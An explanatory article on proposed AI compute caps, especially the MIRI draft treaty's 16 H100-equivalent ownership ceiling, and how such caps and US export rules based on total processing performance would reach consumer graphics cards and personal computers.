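# Restrictions on consumer graphics cards and personal computers under limits on AI computing power

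## Why limits on AI computing power reach personal computers

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that people, companies or states may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups that want governments to slow or halt the development of more capable AI have proposed such caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a compute cap, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

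The chips that such a treaty would limit are similar to those in graphics cards, which produce the images on a gaming PC's screen. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sells both kinds, and they do much the same arithmetic. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between them, and its position would determine whether the law affects only a few dozen companies or also people who play games, edit video, mine cryptocurrency or run a small laboratory.

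### What a graphics processor does

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The main processor of a home computer has perhaps a dozen powerful cores. The GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top card for home computers, has 21,760 small ones, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page.

Graphics suits this design. A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles, and whenever the player turns, the computer has to work out where each triangle's corners now appear on the screen. Each corner is a list of four numbers, and the GPU finds its new position by multiplying that list by a four-by-four grid of numbers, called a matrix. The calculation for one corner doesn't depend on the result for any other, so the GPU can do thousands of these multiplications at the same time.

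A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but with far larger matrices. Each layer takes in a list of numbers representing a piece of text or an image, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result on. Researchers noticed the similarity early, and the image-recognition network that set off the current AI boom in 2012 was trained on two gaming cards.

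Chipmakers have since added matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls them tensor cores, and the hardware database TechPowerUp lists 680 of them on the RTX 5090. Games also use matrix units, so having them in a home computer doesn't mean that its owner trains AI. Nvidia's DLSS software, for example, runs a small neural network on them to sharpen the picture and insert extra frames between those the GPU has drawn in the ordinary way.

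### Counting operations, and what they buy

One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Moving one corner of a triangle takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, or 28 FLOP. A scene with a million corners, redrawn 60 times a second, needs 28 × 1,000,000 × 60, or about 1.7 billion, operations per second (FLOP/s). FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s the rate of doing it, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people often confuse the two.

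AI hardware is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers, a short format that trades precision for speed. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the speed is half that for work that cannot use "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. Proposals for compute caps use this lower figure, about 990 trillion, as "one H100-equivalent". At that speed, a chip would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

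AI uses computing power for training and for running the trained model. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Running the model, which engineers call inference, computes an answer without changing the weights.

Training a language model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each word or word fragment, and training takes about 6. A small model with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion FLOP to produce one fragment, which a gaming card can handle easily. Training the same model on a trillion fragments needs 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or a year and a half on an H100 at top speed. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of new data,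 falls between the two and takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training.

Running models takes up most of the world's AI computing, because a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. A limit on training doesn't restrict the running of finished models, but the same chip can do both jobs, so a limit on chips restricts both, as well as gaming.

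### An AI chip beside a gaming card

The table compares the H100, in the version that goes into large servers, with the RTX 5090.

| | H100 | GeForce RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $31,000 (2025) | $1,999 at launch; from $6,599 in the US in November 2026 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB a second | 1,792 GB a second |
| Direct link to other chips | NVLink, 900 GB a second | none |
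| Maximum power | 700 watts | 575 watts |
| Cooling | relies on the server | its own heatsink and fans |
| Usual setting | servers of four or eight | one to a PC |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The price of the RTX 5090, a gaming card, has been moving closer to that level and had reached $5,000 by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In that article, Hassam Nasir attributes the rise to suppliers diverting scarce components to AI data centres. The November figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. In Germany, the cheapest cards peaked above €8,000 and had fallen to about €7,176 by 30 November, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026). The AI boom is therefore already raising prices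 for gamers, without any cap in force.

A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A weight in 16-bit form occupies two bytes, so the gaming card's 32 GB can hold at most 16 billion weights and the H100's 80 GB can hold 40 billion. Either chip can run much larger models than it can train, because training also requires storing the pending correction to each weight and a record of past corrections. The usual training methods take around 16 bytes per weight, which lowers the limits to about 2 billion weights on the gaming card and 5 billion on the H100.

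Links between chips matter because engineers train leading models on thousands of chips at once, and these must exchange results constantly. H100s do this over NVLink. Two RTX 5090s have to use PCI Express, the general-purpose connection inside a PC, which carries 128 GB a second on Nvidia's figures for the same generation, a seventh as much as NVLink. Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post in favour of regulating AI chips, that delays and small memories make a group of weak chips much less useful than the sum of their speeds would suggest. He writes that the largest successful training run over scattered machines had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the leading scale, and that it used AI chips.

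Heat and electricity also limit the computing power of a personal computer. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* datasheet shows that the plug-in card version of the H100 has a heatsink but no fan, so it depends on a server's airflow. The RTX 5090 has its own cooling, but Nvidia asks for a 1,000-watt power supply. The workstation builder Puget Systems warns in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* that a second card in the same PC causes problems with both heat and power. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, but an ordinary American household circuit delivers only about 1,800.

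The RTX 5090 and the H100 differ less in raw arithmetic speed than in memory and links to other chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, but the RTX 5090 is at the top of that hardware, and its matrix units are one generation newer than the H100's. This is a problem for regulators because TPP, the score that US export rules give a chip, is based on speed.

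### Why advocates of a halt start with chips

AI needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why governments can control the chips more easily than the rest.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and fill buildings the size of football fields. Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, and only one person can use it at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at no cost, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Chips are also easier to measure than talent, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed but has no comparable way to assess a research team. Lastly, the supply chain is narrow. According to MIRI, Nvidia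 designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Home computers are harder to inspect than data centres, but their graphics cards depend on the same narrow supply chain. A single gaming card uses about as much electricity as a small heater, and satellite images will not reveal it. Counting cards across millions of homes is also harder than counting chips in a few hundred data centres. But Nvidia designs both gaming cards and data-centre AI chips, and TSMC makes both, so controls at the factory or the point of sale could reach consumer cards even where inspection could not.

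*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges several weaknesses in regulating AI through computing power. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, thresholds need revision as algorithms improve, and consumer chips are becoming powerful enough that people could use them for the purposes that export controls were meant to prevent. This last problem might lead to restrictions on consumer hardware. One reader wrote "Don't let them gimp consumer hardware" under *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, a 2024 Tom's Hardware article about the paper.

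### Four kinds of cap

A cap on a *training run* limits the total FLOP that anyone may spend on training one model. The MIRI agreement would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². A single H100 at top speed would take 32 years to reach the limit and about four months to reach the approval threshold. Because the cap applies to training itself, it covers people who rent chips as well as those who own them. H100s cost $3.28 an hour on the cloud market in September 2026, according to a Korean news site's report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Four months at that rate would cost roughly $9,200, and usually at least double that in practice, since real training runs seldom sustain even half of a chip's top speed. An ambitious hobbyist could come near the approval threshold, though not someone who only plays games or runs finished models.

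A cap on a *cluster* limits how many chips may work together in one place, and whether it reaches personal computers depends on the threshold. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report any cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The MIRI agreement sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about 6,000 times lower. No household could approach the American threshold, but MIRI's is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

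An *ownership ceiling* counts all the chips that one owner or site holds without registration and monitoring, whether or not they are connected. Ten cards in ten separate PCs are counted together even though they don't form a cluster. Of the four kinds, this one affects private individuals most directly because it concerns possession. A cryptocurrency miner with a garage full of cards could exceed the ceiling without ever training a model.

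A cap on *chip production* applies to factories, so buyers would not need permission, but they would face higher prices or shortages. The MIRI agreement would monitor AI chip plants or shut them down. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a monitored slowdown by the United States and China, keeps a limit on consumer chips as a fallback in case production heads toward about twice the present level.

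### The law in late 2026

As of the end of November 2026, no country appears to limit how many graphics cards a private person may own because of AI. Existing rules concern trade across borders and foreign customers. Since November 2023 the United States has barred exports to China of cards as powerful as the RTX 4090, the predecessor of the RTX 5090. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, it began to require identity checks on chipmakers' customers as part of a scheme for selling certain chips to China. In November the Commerce Department unveiled a rule that, once in effect, will require data centres abroad to restrict remote use of American AI chips by companies from China and other countries that Washington considers risky, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre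 chip and successor to the H100, in January 2026 by telling firms to buy it only in special circumstances such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

Export law can still affect people buying a computer in a shop. In October 2026, a Micro Center in Tustin, California, asked the buyer of a PC with an RTX 5090 for photo identification, the address where it would be kept, its intended use and a signed promise never to let it leave the country. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* is based on the buyer's Reddit post. The form was Micro Center's own policy, and the company gave no reason for it.

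Other measures remain proposals. The Remote Access Security Act, a US bill on foreign use of rented chips, passed the House of Representatives but by November had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew a draft system of worldwide export licences for AI chips in March. No government has adopted the MIRI agreement or Plan A, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a treaty like theirs does not yet exist.

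## Ceilings on how many chips one owner may hold

Two proposals for an ownership ceiling come from people at MIRI, and one ceiling is twice as high as the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. On the book's website, they acknowledge that they advocate controlling how many advanced AI chips individuals can own. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They estimate that nine would cost at least $270,000.

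The MIRI agreement's ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents first appeared in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is also on the book's website. A footnote in the draft describes the ceiling as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" and probably still safe for some time. The draft says its numbers should be treated as guesses.

Both ceilings apply to unmonitored chips, so an owner who accepts monitoring could hold more chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would limit what an individual owns, while Scher and colleagues, when announcing their agreement, described a limit on the chips in "any one unmonitored facility", whoever owns them.

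### How the MIRI agreement counts chips

The agreement defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host computers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job.

*Combined capacity* is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and sixteen of them score 253,440. The sum includes no deduction for slow links or small memories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in training but consider speed more important. If Scott Alexander is right that a group of weak chips is much less useful than the sum of their speeds suggests, this method overstates what a room full of gaming PCs can do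 compared with two purpose-built servers.

The total has to exceed 16, so two servers with eight H100s each are allowed. The draft's examples of covered clusters include three such servers in the same building and a single GB200 NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's newer chips.

The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, even if they have no connection to each other. It doesn't define "the same place", though the example of the three servers suggests that a building counts as one place. Read literally, the rule would add together the gaming cards of everyone in a large apartment block. That result is almost certainly unintended, and a final text would have to exclude it.

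The 25-gigabit condition covers chips in different places with fast links between them. The threshold is about 3 gigabytes a second, roughly a three-hundredth of what NVLink carries between H100s. Scher and colleagues chose it because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so two households don't count as a cluster merely because both are online.

Chips *working on the same job* count as one cluster at any distance and any link speed. Because engineers can spread a training run over several sites, each site's ceiling has to be low enough to make combining sites impractical. The same-job condition also covers work other than AI. Graphics cards that volunteers lend to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on home computers, would seem to form a covered cluster if they counted as AI chips.

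It is unclear whether consumer chips would count. The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and includes GPUs, NPUs (the small AI processors in many new laptops) and possibly any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. It leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex. In their notes on the definitions, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they rely on total capacity instead. Yet their notes on factory monitoring say AI chips are easy to tell apart from chips such as those in smartphones. Someone who helped write the book's online material has said that banning top consumer cards would be "not so bad", but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The number of gaming cards that make up 16 H100-equivalents depends on the metric, which the next section covers.

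### What an owner would have to do

Article V of the agreement would require every covered cluster to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is, but the drafters expect authorities to move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared facilities, where the owners would use them over the internet. They don't consider this onerous, since many companies already rent computing power that way. Remote access would suit a laboratory that trains models better than someone who needs the chip in their own computer.

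The government would keep a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before any chip moved. Broken chips would still count as working until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could sell the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from owners or offer cheap electricity to those who move them. They add that the US government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment if it paid compensation.

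Owners below the ceiling have fewer duties and may keep their chips at home or in a laboratory, as long as they don't combine them into a covered cluster or use them for forbidden training. Governments would still make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales, which according to the notes means sales above a single H100-equivalent. A buyer could therefore attract official attention long before reaching 16. The drafters considered a formal register of all such chips but left it out, partly because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

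### The limits on training

The ceiling works together with the agreement's limits on training runs. Anyone may train a model without reporting it if the training uses less than 10²² FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per weight for each word fragment, so this limit allows a model with 8 billion weights to be trained on about 200 billion fragments. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million fragments takes about 1/2,000 as much computation, so most hobby projects would stay far below the limit.

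For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code and training data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft on the book's website is milder on this point, because 30 days without an answer would count as approval. Under the MIRI agreement, officials could make exceptions to the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

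A separate ban on further training of models that existed before the agreement starts at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so the drafters see no feasible way to stop people from running them and try only to prevent large modifications. A hobbyist could keep using such a model at home.

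The time a collection of chips needs to reach each limit is the limit divided by the chips' combined speed. At top speed, sixteen H100s do 16 × 990 trillion, or 1.584 × 10¹⁶, operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 63 million seconds, or 731 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, a more typical rate, the same run takes five years.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (approval) | 10²³ FLOP (ban for older models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban for new models) |
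|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days / 292 days | 3.2 years / 8 years | 32 years / 80 years |
| 8 | 15 days / 37 days | 146 days / 1 year | 4 years / 10 years |
| 16 | 7 days / 18 days | 73 days / 183 days | 2 years / 5 years |
| 64 | 2 days / 5 days | 18 days / 46 days | 6 months / 15 months |

In each cell, the first figure is for full speed and the second for 40 per cent of it, with 16-bit numbers.

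Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume 8-bit numbers and half of top speed. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the two differences cancel. The agreement counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so an owner who trains with 8-bit numbers reaches the limit sooner. At 40 per cent of top speed with 8-bit numbers, sixteen H100s would need two and a half years.

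The ceiling makes the 10²⁴ ban hard to break with unmonitored hardware, since few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips on one job for two to five years. It does much less to enforce the other limits. Sixteen unmonitored chips can pass the approval threshold in one to three weeks, and even a single H100 can do it within a year. No ceiling that lets people own one H100 could prevent that, so compliance would depend on owners obeying the law or on someone reporting them. A lawful cluster could also break the ban on modifying older models in two and a half to six months.

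These limits are far stricter than any a government has tried. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as the first compute threshold in force. For most models, the order required only a report, and only above 10²⁶ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would take 200 years to perform. The MIRI agreement would ban training at one hundredth of that level.

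### Why 10²⁴, and why 16

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. The institute would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can measure that until after training, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring chips. FLOP also correlates reasonably well with an AI's abilities, as long as algorithms and data don't improve much.

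Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the compute used to train near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), though it didn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins.

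The ceiling of 16 follows partly from that limit. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 is the most chips an owner can have if the forbidden run is to take at least two years. The two-year target is a judgement that the drafters don't derive from anything else. They consider it "somewhat impractical" for an owner to keep going that long, and MIRI adds that such a run would be longer than any before it and might attract attention.

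Their other reasons are that a lower ceiling would affect more people and give inspectors more places to find. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, and nobody would reach that much computing power by accident with "a few old gaming consoles" at home. MIRI says it chose its computing thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. According to Scher and colleagues, authorities can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult.

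MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and the drafters' timetable supports this. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, but an appendix allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 H100s running at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days. For the smallest clusters, the ceiling would depend heavily on owners reporting themselves, at least in the early years. Scher and colleagues nevertheless think the limit might have to fall to eight.

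### The case for 64

One reader of the agreement calculated that the ceiling could be four times higher. He or she started from the largest training runs of the time, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and noted that sixteen H100s at half speed would need 1,981 years to match one. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the reader argued, a ceiling could safely allow much more than 16. The proposal was to set it so that an owner would need about 50 years to train a frontier model, even if better algorithms made training ten times cheaper:

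- 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP divided by 10 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Fifty years is about 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so the cluster may do about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.
- An H100 at half speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴, which gives about 64 H100s.

One of the drafters replied that the gap arose mostly because the reader had started from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the agreement forbids training above 10²⁴. An owner running 64 H100s at full speed could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The drafter also recommended assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed and so cut the reader's answer to about 32. Another commenter objected that algorithms had improved by far more than ten times over the previous 50 years.

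The reply explains why 64 doesn't fit the agreement but doesn't answer the reader's main point, that people had already trained models with hundreds of times more computation than the agreement allows and nothing terrible had happened. MIRI addresses this in its case for 10²⁴ FLOP, arguing that the limit has to account for better algorithms by the time a treaty takes effect, and that frontier models might already be close to dangerous abilities such as doing AI research on their own. Someone who rejects this caution would choose a higher FLOP limit, and the ceiling on chips could then rise in proportion.

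### The argument from unequal errors

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it is worth working out exactly how many chips can be held together before the collection becomes risky. In an online answer accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they admit that "something would be lost" under a ceiling of eight chips. But they argue for setting the limit low, because one that is too low hampers a few people in interesting projects, while one that is too high means that everyone dies.

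In terms of expected costs, lowering a ceiling is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss in a catastrophe, exceeds the cost to owners. Suppose, for illustration, that lowering it from 16 H100s to eight would cost a thousand owners $100,000 each, or $100 million in all. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The loss of all eight billion people would then come to $80 quadrillion, and the lower ceiling would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800 million.

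That seems a strong case for eight, but the same reasoning could justify a much lower limit. Suppose a further cut took powerful cards from 50 million gamers, at a cost of $1,000 each. The total cost would rise to $50 billion, and the cut would be worth it if it reduced the risk by one in 1.6 million, which is 500 times the reduction needed before but still tiny. Anyone who thinks that gaming cards add even that much risk would have to support taking them away, so the argument alone doesn't justify stopping at any limit above zero. Choosing a limit this way requires an estimate of how much risk each extra chip adds, which is close to the question that Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity shouldn't try to answer precisely.

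The relevant risk is the amount added by letting private owners hold, for example, sixteen chips instead of eight. Someone can believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still think this added risk is negligible. With 2025 algorithms, a model trained for two years on sixteen H100s would have less training than several that anyone can already download. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about later methods, because researchers could study existing models and find algorithms that need far less computing power. The strength of the case for a limit of eight therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve while a treaty is in force, which a later section discusses.

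A ceiling that is too low could also add to the danger. Inspectors would have to look for more and smaller clusters, which Scher and colleagues say is harder, and countries might refuse to sign a treaty that affected many of their citizens. MIRI writes that setting its training limits too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public with restrictions that have almost no benefit.

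Still, the argument is reasonable for a choice between eight and 16 H100s. Hardly any private person owns that many, so either ceiling would affect few people, and governments could later raise a ceiling that was too strict but couldn't undo an extinction. The argument weakens as the ceiling gets closer to the hardware that ordinary people own, because it would then affect more than "a few people".

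### Changing the number

The MIRI agreement would let the Director-General of its technical body change the ceiling or the FLOP limits immediately, without a vote, if waiting would pose a security risk. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General for four years. Such a change would last thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries and decides by consensus, approved keeping it longer.

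The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site includes the same thirty-day power, but its council would have 15 countries and would decide by majority vote if it couldn't agree within 24 hours. A cut to the ceiling would therefore be easier to keep than under the MIRI agreement, where either the United States or China could let it lapse.

An emergency cut to the ceiling could put owners in violation immediately. A laboratory with 12 H100s would comply with a ceiling of 16 but break the rules as soon as the Director-General lowered it to 8. Article V allows 120 days for consolidating chips when the agreement first takes effect, but it includes no similar period for later changes. Raising the ceiling permanently would also require both countries' consent, which weakens the reply that governments can easily correct a ceiling that turns out to be too low.

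### A compute cap without a ceiling on chips

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap sets no limit on how many chips a person may own. Its upper limit on computation is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the MIRI agreement, and its "Danger Threshold" is 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which that agreement would require approval. Governments would report "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the draft doesn't define "large". It provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, but no emergency power.

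The draft would still affect people with powerful home computers, because it bans the possession and use of AI systems above the upper limit as well as their development. It has no exception for models that already exist. Someone who kept a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on a hard drive would break the law, even without owning a chip that could run it.

The lower threshold would affect more people, because anyone "developing or using" a system above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow the applicable safeguards. Even the small model in the earlier example, which a gaming card can run, is almost 50 times over that threshold. The MIRI agreement would not restrict someone running that model, because it limits hardware and training but lets people keep the models they already have.

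## How a rule tells a graphics card from an AI chip

Total processing performance (TPP), the score that determines how many gaming cards fit under the MIRI ceiling, comes from American export law. Export officials also look at a chip's area and the customers it is meant for, because some gaming cards have a higher TPP than chips that Nvidia builds for AI data centres.

### Total processing performance

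Scher and colleagues give the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"Mac" stands for multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. MacTOPS is how many trillion of them a chip can do per second without the sparsity shortcut, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

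The H100's score of 15,840, for example, is 2 × 495 × 16. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but each operation counts half as much.

Advertised speeds would be misleading if the score ignored bit length. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, but the RTX 5090's figure is for 4-bit numbers. Both figures also assume sparsity. Without sparsity, the RTX 5090 does 1,676 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its score is 1,676 × 4, or 6,704, which is 42 per cent of the H100's score.

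If a chip's results differ by number format, the highest one counts. The RTX 5090 is faster than the H100 on the 32-bit numbers that games mostly use, with about 105 trillion operations a second compared with 67 trillion. The H100 still scores higher overall because of its matrix units.

The table applies the formula to manufacturers' published speeds. The last column gives the smallest number of chips that would exceed the ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP.

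| Chip | Main use | Memory | TPP | H100-equivalents | Number above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | data centres | 180 GB | 36,000 | 2.27 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | data centres | 80 GB | 15,840 | 1 | 17 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | workstations | 96 GB | about 8,000 | 0.51 | 32 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | gaming | 32 GB | 6,704 | 0.42 | 38 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | gaming | 24 GB | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 |
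| GeForce RTX 5080 | gaming | 16 GB | 3,602 | 0.23 | 71 |
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT | gaming | 16 GB | 3,114 | 0.20 | 82 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | gaming | 16 GB | 2,400 | 0.15 | 106 |
| Nvidia H20 | data centres | 96 GB | 2,368 | 0.15 | 108 |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | gaming | 24 GB | 2,272 | 0.14 | 112 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | AI on a desk | 128 GB | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 |
| GeForce RTX 5070 | gaming | 12 GB | 1,976 | 0.12 | 129 |

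Forty-seven RTX 4090s in one place add up to 248,395, which is below the ceiling. A forty-eighth brings the total to 253,680, which exceeds the ceiling by 240 points, or about a tenth of one per cent. Rounding can change this result. The RTX 4090 does 330.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If that figure is rounded to 330, each card counts as exactly a third of an H100, and 48 cards equal the ceiling without exceeding it. The annex, which the drafters have left unwritten, would have to specify which figure to use.

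Export law has a precedent for adding scores together. The regulations require exporters of AI hardware to add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

The conversion also shows which buyers officials would notice if they monitored sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s exceed that level, though two do not. Three RTX 4090s also exceed it, by 15 points. A small workshop that builds PCs for video editors could easily order three of either card.

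### Performance density and the American thresholds

Buyers can get around a limit on a single chip's score by using several small chips instead of one large one. American rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only the parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,840 / 814, or 19.5. The RTX 5090 has a density of 8.9, partly because some of a gaming chip's area is used for graphics functions that do not add to the score.

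The Commerce Department set the present thresholds in October 2023, when it replaced its earlier criteria for AI chips with two simplified paragraphs (Federal Register, 2023). A data-centre chip falls under the stricter paragraph if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The other paragraph covers less powerful chips, which either score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or score at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

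By these numbers alone, much of Nvidia's gaming range would face the stricter controls. The RTX 5070, which went on sale at $549, scores 1,976 and has a density of 7.5. The RTX 5080 has a density of 9.5. Both cards stay off the list because of an exemption for chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres.

A rule based on density can also underrate AI chips. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese data centres, with 96 GB of memory and the same fast links as the H100, but its density is only 2.9, lower than that of a mid-priced gaming card.

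The MIRI agreement doesn't use density and has less need for it, because its ceiling applies to the total for a site. An owner therefore gains nothing by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

### What the score leaves out

TPP overstates how well gaming cards train models, partly because of how the cards handle the running total in each multiply-accumulate. A chip can keep this total as a 16-bit or a 32-bit number. The most common 16-bit format can't represent 2,049, so a chip that adds 1 to 2,048 gets 2,048 again. Many small products would disappear this way in a long sum, so developers normally train models with 32-bit totals. The H100 does this at full speed, but GeForce cards do it at half speed because Nvidia deliberately limits them.

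At that lower speed, an RTX 4090 does 165 trillion operations a second, a sixth of what an H100 does rather than a third. Matching 16 H100s would then take 96 RTX 4090s or 76 RTX 5090s. The agreement defines an H100-equivalent both as a TPP of 15,840 and as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Neither definition specifies the format of the total. Using the lower speed would double the number of gaming cards that a person could own.

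A maker can also raise a chip's score without making it better at ordinary training. Nvidia's B300 is about as fast as the B200 on 16-bit numbers but much faster on 4-bit ones, which developers use mainly to run finished models. As a result, the B300 scores above 50,000, compared with 36,000 for the B200.

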